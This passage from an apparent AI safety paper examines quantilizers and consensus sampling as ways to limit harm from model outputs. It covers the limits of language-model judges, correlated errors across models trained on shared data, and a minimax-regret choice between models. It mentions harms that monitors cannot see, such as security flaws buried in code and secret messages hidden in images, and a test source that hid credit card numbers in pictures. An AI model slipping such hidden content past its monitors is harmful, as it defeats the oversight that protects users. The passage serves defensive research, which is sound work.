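Recognizing harm is the more serious difficulty. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they used as judges make mistakes. Some harms may be impossible to spot by reading the output. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of a security flaw buried in a long program and a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. If a judge misses every case, the measured harm rate is zero. The bound based on L still covers these harms. Direct tests can therefore make up for what the operator doesn't know about the selection when harms are common, or when they are rare but someone can describe them, but not when they are the unforeseen harms that quantilizers are meant to limit.

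### Sampling where several models agree

Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling also works without a definition of harm. Suppose the operator has three models and assumes at least two are safe. One model gives an answer a probability of 10%, and the other two give it 0.1% each. If the method draws that answer, it accepts it with a probability of about 3%, which is the average of the two lowest probabilities (0.1%) divided by the average of all three (3.4%).

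If the operator allows four attempts and treats a failure to answer as harmless, the risk is at most four times the average risk of the two safest models. Using the answers as the base of a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 raises that limit to 40 times the average.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with four attempts it produced a picture for every prompt. The two safe sources were the same model, which made the test easier. Separately trained models may agree very little on long texts, where small differences in style build up. The method therefore suits short factual answers and yes-or-no decisions better than detailed plans.

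Shared training data create a different problem. If the same filter has made the ruinous plan 13.7 times as common in all three models, they will assign it the same probability, and the method will accept it whenever one of them generates it. Such overlap is likely, since OpenAI and Anthropic both list Common Crawl among their datasets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that filtered versions of it made up more than 80% of the training text of Llama and GPT-3.

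Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

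In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on 14.1% of them.

This evidence doesn't show that shared crawls are the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests training data, similar further training and similar architectures as possible explanations. Some questions also have a wrong answer that would tempt anyone. The evidence from open-ended writing, which is closer to what a quantilizer samples, is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity comes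 from answering the same prompt, though some remains after they account for this.

An operator could look for models that share less training data, such as one trained on openly licensed books and court records and another trained on web pages. Their mistakes would probably be more independent than those of models trained on the same crawl, but the models would also agree less often, so the method would leave more prompts unanswered.

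### Choosing a remedy without knowing the filter

The operator may have to choose before learning how the filter treated harmful text. Manski recommends the minimax-regret rule for such decisions. Under this rule, the operator works out the most that each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then picks the option for which that figure is smallest.

The table applies the rule to the earlier example, on the assumption that the ruinous plan causes 1,000 units of harm and that the three options are worth 20, 12 and 15 before subtracting harm. The open model has a published corpus in which L is 1.1 for this topic.

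| Option | Net value if the closed model's filter kept all the harmful articles | Net value if it ignored harm | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model, q = 0.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 7.6 |
| Closed model, q = 0.5 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Open model, q = 0.1 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 4.7 |

The rule chooses the open model, although the closed one at q = 0.1 would have been better if its filtering did not depend on harm. The choice depends on how much capability the operator gives up. If the open model's plans were worth 10 instead of 15, the rule would choose the closed model at q = 0.1. If the ruinous plan did a million units of harm, that harm would outweigh all of these gains, and the rule would choose the open model whether its plans were worth 10 or 15.
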